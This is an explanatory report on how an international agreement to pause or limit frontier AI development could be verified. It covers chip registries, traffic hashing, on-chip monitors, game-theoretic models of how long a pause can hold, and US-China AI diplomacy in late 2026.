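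Of the differences between frontier AI and nuclear weapons, the danger to the builder most favours restraint. A nuclear arsenal can harm its owner through an accident or by provoking an attack, but a rival's bomb is normally the greater worry. A government convinced that AI endangers its builder has a reason to stop whether or not it trusts its rivals. It also has a reason to share its evidence, since a rival that raises its estimate of *r* or *H* will want to build less. The rival may suspect a trick to slow it down, particularly if the government sharing the evidence is still building AI itself.

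The makers of the first atomic bomb briefly worried about a danger of this kind, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton later said that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. The Manhattan Project's scientists calculated from known physics that the risk was negligible and went ahead. AI developers have no comparable calculation, so two governments can look at the same evidence and sincerely disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or a race that both should want to run.

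## Could an AI agreement reassure rivals as nuclear inspections do?

Nuclear inspectors reassure a rival by checking material that is scarce, hard to make and easy to measure. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chips used to train models. Few factories can make these chips, training a frontier model takes many thousands of them running for weeks or months, and a data centre that holds so many is hard to hide. An AI agreement could therefore begin as nuclear safeguards do, with each state declaring its chips and inspectors checking the declaration.

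A state that wants to turn reactor fuel into a bomb must take the fuel out of the plant, so inspectors can look for missing material. But a state can break an AI agreement without moving any chips, because the same chips that are used to answer customers' questions can also train a forbidden model. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

### Counting chips and checking their work

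Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a registry of AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines in those factories. Inspectors would visit a random selection to check that owners still had their chips and that nobody had gathered unregistered ones into a large cluster. The registry would start with a census based on chip makers' records. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find most existing chips, because a few large companies own them, but accept that it could hardly prove no government had a secret data centre.

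Nobody knows how small a secret data centre would have to be to escape notice. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), current methods can find a large one but might not find a facility the size of a single rack.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to audit the work done in declared data centres. Inspectors would record the time and a hash of all data entering or leaving. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The method cannot reveal anything about chips in an undeclared building.

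Aarne and Petrie would also add a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" to the chip, an extra processor in a tamper-resistant case that can prove what the chip has done and, if states want, block forbidden work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Availability |
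|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with inspections | Missing chips, and unregistered clusters at known sites | What a registered chip computes, and chips hidden before the census | Chip makers' records exist, and export rules already define which chips matter |
| Satellite images and intelligence | Large secret data centres | Perhaps a few racks in an ordinary building | Governments can use them now |
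| Auditing a data centre's traffic | Undeclared work on declared chips | Any work on undeclared chips | A research proposal |
| Monitors built into chips | Forbidden training, and tampering with the chip | Older chips without monitors, and attacks that defeat them | Possibly several years away |

Better algorithms weaken every method that depends on finding large numbers of chips. Suppose a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips to train, and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds each year. After three years about 3,700 chips would be enough, and after five about 400. Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the most capable models will still come from the largest data centres. That is a good answer for an agreement that sets rules for a frontier that keeps advancing, but not for a pause, in which the leaders' models stop improving while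 the number of chips needed to match them falls. Aarne and Petrie expect states to keep renegotiating the limits.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on the research itself, including ways to find secret projects and monitor organisations known to do risky work. An experiment that improves an algorithm may leave little physical trace, so inspectors would depend more on information from people. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would supplement chip tracking with interviews and whistleblowers, since even a secret data centre needs researchers, hardware suppliers and cooling technicians. Opposition groups revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in much the same way.

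Theft of a model is also harder to detect than theft of plutonium, because copying a model leaves the original in place and the accounts show no loss. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one chip to extract a powerful model from a protected system. Inspectors are therefore more likely to control who trains the most capable models than who uses them afterwards, and they cannot recall a model whose weights are already public.

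### How long a pause could last

An agreement also has to give each state time to respond if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two powers, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to stop making their AI more capable while continuing safety research.

Gan first asks how long the follower would need to catch up in secret. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader. Diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but much less near the end. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, despite starting only six months behind.

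In a simpler version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *k*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is now the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *k* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped and *k* is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lag. If there is no diffusion, it takes no longer than the lag.

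A pause stops new models but not the building of data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. If the follower started one after a year of honest restraint, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, or 5.7 months after two years. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any delay before it can restart its own programme, so the window shrinks during the pause even though neither side's models have changed.

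If mutual restraint is worth 0, Gan's payoffs are 0.7 for advancing alone, −1.5 for a race and −1.9 for pausing alone. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. In the notation used for nuclear weapons, *g* is 2.2, *l* is 1.9 and *c* is 1.5, where *c* includes the added danger of a race as well as its expense. A secret advance is no longer worthwhile when *c* is greater than (1 − *d*)*g*, so the chance of timely detection, *d*, must be at least 32%.

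That chance depends on how closely the two sides watch each other. If monitoring would produce *m* findings a month on average against a cheat, the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is

*d* = 1 − *e*^(−*mw*).

For *d* to reach 32%, *mw* must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* can be as low as 0.032, so a finding would take 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the monitoring the two sides need.

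In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each side's payoff by 27*m*, and avoiding a race raises it by 1.5, so neither side will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that limit, the window must be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) | Can cooperation hold? |
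|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last to month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret advance to succeed. If it costs twice as much, the two sides need a window of nearly 14 months and have only 12, so they cannot cooperate even at the start. With a two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme, cooperation can last only to month 10.9.

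More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost, an agreement needs a window of only 3.45 months, so the rivals could start one. Gan also finds that the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5 if the follower agrees to match the leader's safety research, because the pause is then safer and worth more to both.

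The test matters for real proposals such as Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. In Gan's main example, cooperation fails in less than two years.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's dates follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan says the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The cost of monitoring is also invented. The more general result, that growing computing power shortens the time to respond, does not depend on these numbers.

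A greater shared danger gives both sides more reason to want a pause, but it can also make the pause harder to enforce. In the main example, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If Gan instead uses the risk in the underlying scenario, about 80%, the leader would at first rather let a cheater go ahead than restart and make a catastrophe even more likely. Its threat to respond is then not credible, as in a game of chicken. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

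Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the leader's frozen models. That may be true if the follower can use a temporary lead to launch a cyberattack or coerce its rival. But if the only milestone that matters is AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, cheating would not give the follower a decisive advantage. In the same calibration, the leader would still reach that milestone first even if it did not notice the cheating for 36 months, because its own research is much faster.

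Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, as mutual building does when nuclear inspections sometimes fail. Monitoring that is just good enough to deter a calculating rival offers little protection against one that cheats anyway, because that rival's secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, the two sides would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times as many as either would pay for.

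### Compared with the nuclear timetable

Gan's critical window of 6.89 months falls between the IAEA's timeliness goals of three months for spent fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. The goal for separated plutonium is one month, so on these numbers AI inspectors could take longer to report than inspectors monitoring plutonium and still be in time.

However, turning spent fuel into bomb parts takes about as long after ten years of compliance as on the first day, so the agency can set a fixed goal for how quickly to detect cheating. In Gan's model, a fixed goal stops working. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met a one-year goal, but the follower passed the leader more than a month earlier. Inspectors of an AI pause would have to detect cheating faster each year, or the pause would have to end sooner.

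Limiting the number of new chips would give rivals more time before cooperation fails. When Gan assumes that computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation fails at month 10.9 instead of 18.9, so slower growth should delay the failure. The nuclear equivalent is a limit on stocks of separated plutonium, which also gives neighbours more time. But a limit on chips would restrict ordinary AI services as well, and each government would have to explain the restrictions to its own companies.

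### Should chips report violations or prevent them?

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. Under the first, which relies on verification alone, owners can use their chips as they like, but other states can ask for proof that they followed the rules. A state that refuses should expect the others to stop complying. Under the second, the chips themselves block forbidden work, such as training a very large model that has not passed safety tests. The rules could change only if all or most member states signed the update cryptographically. A government could not suddenly withdraw, because its chips would still enforce the rules. By contrast, Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave.

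Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that verification alone would probably be more stable. In their model, continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The expected value of cheating is the value of winning multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the cheat's chance of winning. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is better than cooperating only if the cheat's chance of winning is above 74%.

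If an agreement relies on verification alone, a rival that discovers cheating can restart at once, so the cheater's chance of winning may stay close to 50%. Cheating is then worth about 0.68, and both sides are in an assurance game. If chips enforce the rules, a government that secretly found a flaw could free its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. If that raised its chance of winning to 85%, cheating would be worth 1.15 and the agreement would fail.

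This result depends on how much states value winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls from 74% to 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit falls to about 68%.

Enforcement by the chips would have an advantage if a few hours of forbidden work could give one side a decisive lead, because a report would come too late. Aarne and Petrie doubt that so quick a lead is currently plausible. An agreement based on verification could also collapse quickly, leaving both sides with huge numbers of unrestricted chips and a strong reason to hurry.

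Either version requires rivals to trust the monitor on the chip. China would have little reason to rely on a processor designed only by American engineers, and the reverse is also true. Aarne and Petrie suggest a joint design, or two processors, one from each side, that must both authorize the chip before it runs. Inspectors could also test one in every thousand finished chips at random. They would then have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips, but only about a 10% chance of detecting a batch of 100. A hundred chips are too few to train a frontier model, but someone might be able to steal one using a single sabotaged chip.

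A government could also move some of its chips to a secret site and claim that they had been lost or broken. One solution is to make each chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. But whoever issues the licences could then switch off another country's data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose reducing that danger by letting chips accept a licence from any one of several major states.

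### Promising not to use a lead

If the United States would not stop its own programme, it might still try to convince rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint", which in their usage does not mean abstaining. The strategy is meant to reduce the danger that a frightened rival attacks first.

The costly signals that Kydd recommends work badly here, because a state that plans to dominate its rivals has more to gain than a peaceful one by keeping them calm until it is ready. It would therefore make any immediate sacrifice that a peaceful state would. A public promise may not hold either, because a country with overwhelming power may no longer care about its reputation, its leaders may change, or the same leaders may want more once they can take more.

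Patell and Guest consider having a government put valuable assets where it would lose them if it behaved badly. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This would deter an aggressive government only if the chips were worth more to it than domination, and such a government might also take them back by force.

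As less drastic measures, Congress could demand a say before any first strike, and AI developers could instruct their models to respect other countries' sovereignty. The strongest assurance would be to build only AI systems that could not help overpower another state. But rivals would have to check every system they knew of and rule out hidden ones, which may mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Proving that a government cannot misuse a lead in AI therefore requires much the same inspections as proving that it has paused development.

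Patell and Guest think that several measures together could still help if rivals are unsure whether AI can give one country a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain it first, and whether the United States would use it against them. The measures would then only have to make war look like the worse choice. In the payoff table, a credible promise of this kind lowers *l*, the loss from being behind, much as a security guarantee does. It could make a rival less desperate to catch up, but the rival could not use it to check whether the United States was keeping an agreement to pause.

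### What inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman's objection to nuclear inspections, that evidence of compliance can also help an attacker, applies to AI too. A data centre may hold military work, commercial secrets and the weights of valuable models, and an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not these security risks. After subtracting the resources used for monitoring at the start of the pause, each side in Gan's example is only 0.64 better off than in a race. Either side would refuse inspections that exposed secrets worth more than that to it.

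Technical methods can limit what inspections expose. Inspectors who check hashes do not have to read all the traffic, and cameras can show whether anyone has opened a chip but not what the chip is calculating. Under Aarne and Petrie's verification scheme, an owner always knows what it is being asked to prove and can refuse an improper demand, though refusing would look suspicious. They would exempt gaming chips and personal devices.

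These replies work best for declared data centres. To look for hidden ones, inspectors might have to enter a military base or an unexplained industrial building, as nuclear inspectors had to in Iraq. Aarne and Petrie also expect intelligence agencies to watch AI researchers for signs that they have joined a secret project. A government that accepts audits of its companies might still object to this surveillance.

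Critics also worry about the power governments would gain by controlling chips. Aarne and Petrie answer that monitoring alone adds little to the surveillance governments can already carry out, and that rule changes could require wide international consent. They add that if AI proves as dangerous as nuclear technology, governments will want some kind of control anyway. This argument is a reason to design inspections carefully, but it will not reassure a company or citizen who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

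### What exists in December 2026

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

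Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum safety rules, shortly after the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

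The incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it could not replace inspections, because each government decides what to report and one that was secretly breaking an agreement would be unlikely to disclose it. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Shared testing methods would help each side judge its own models, but neither could judge the other's models without access to them.

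The clearest act of restraint has come from a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

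A company can risk a short delay without trusting its rivals. In Gan's example, a leader could stop for 12 months before the follower caught up, so a six-week pause would leave most of its lead intact. But such a pause gives a rival little reason to stop, because Chinese officials cannot check whether Anthropic has delayed its training, and Anthropic's promise does not bind other American companies.

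Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposed legislation would produce better evidence. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The evaluators could tell whether a declared training run had started, but they would report to the American government, so China would learn only what Washington chose to share.

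On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Even if the signatories keep every promise, the Call will not show the United States or China whether the other is holding back.

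Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Independent inspectors could give rivals information that neither side controlled, but Guterres can only request this and cannot send inspectors into data centres himself. The General Assembly's unanimous resolution of December 1961 was a similar first step towards the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature six and a half years later.
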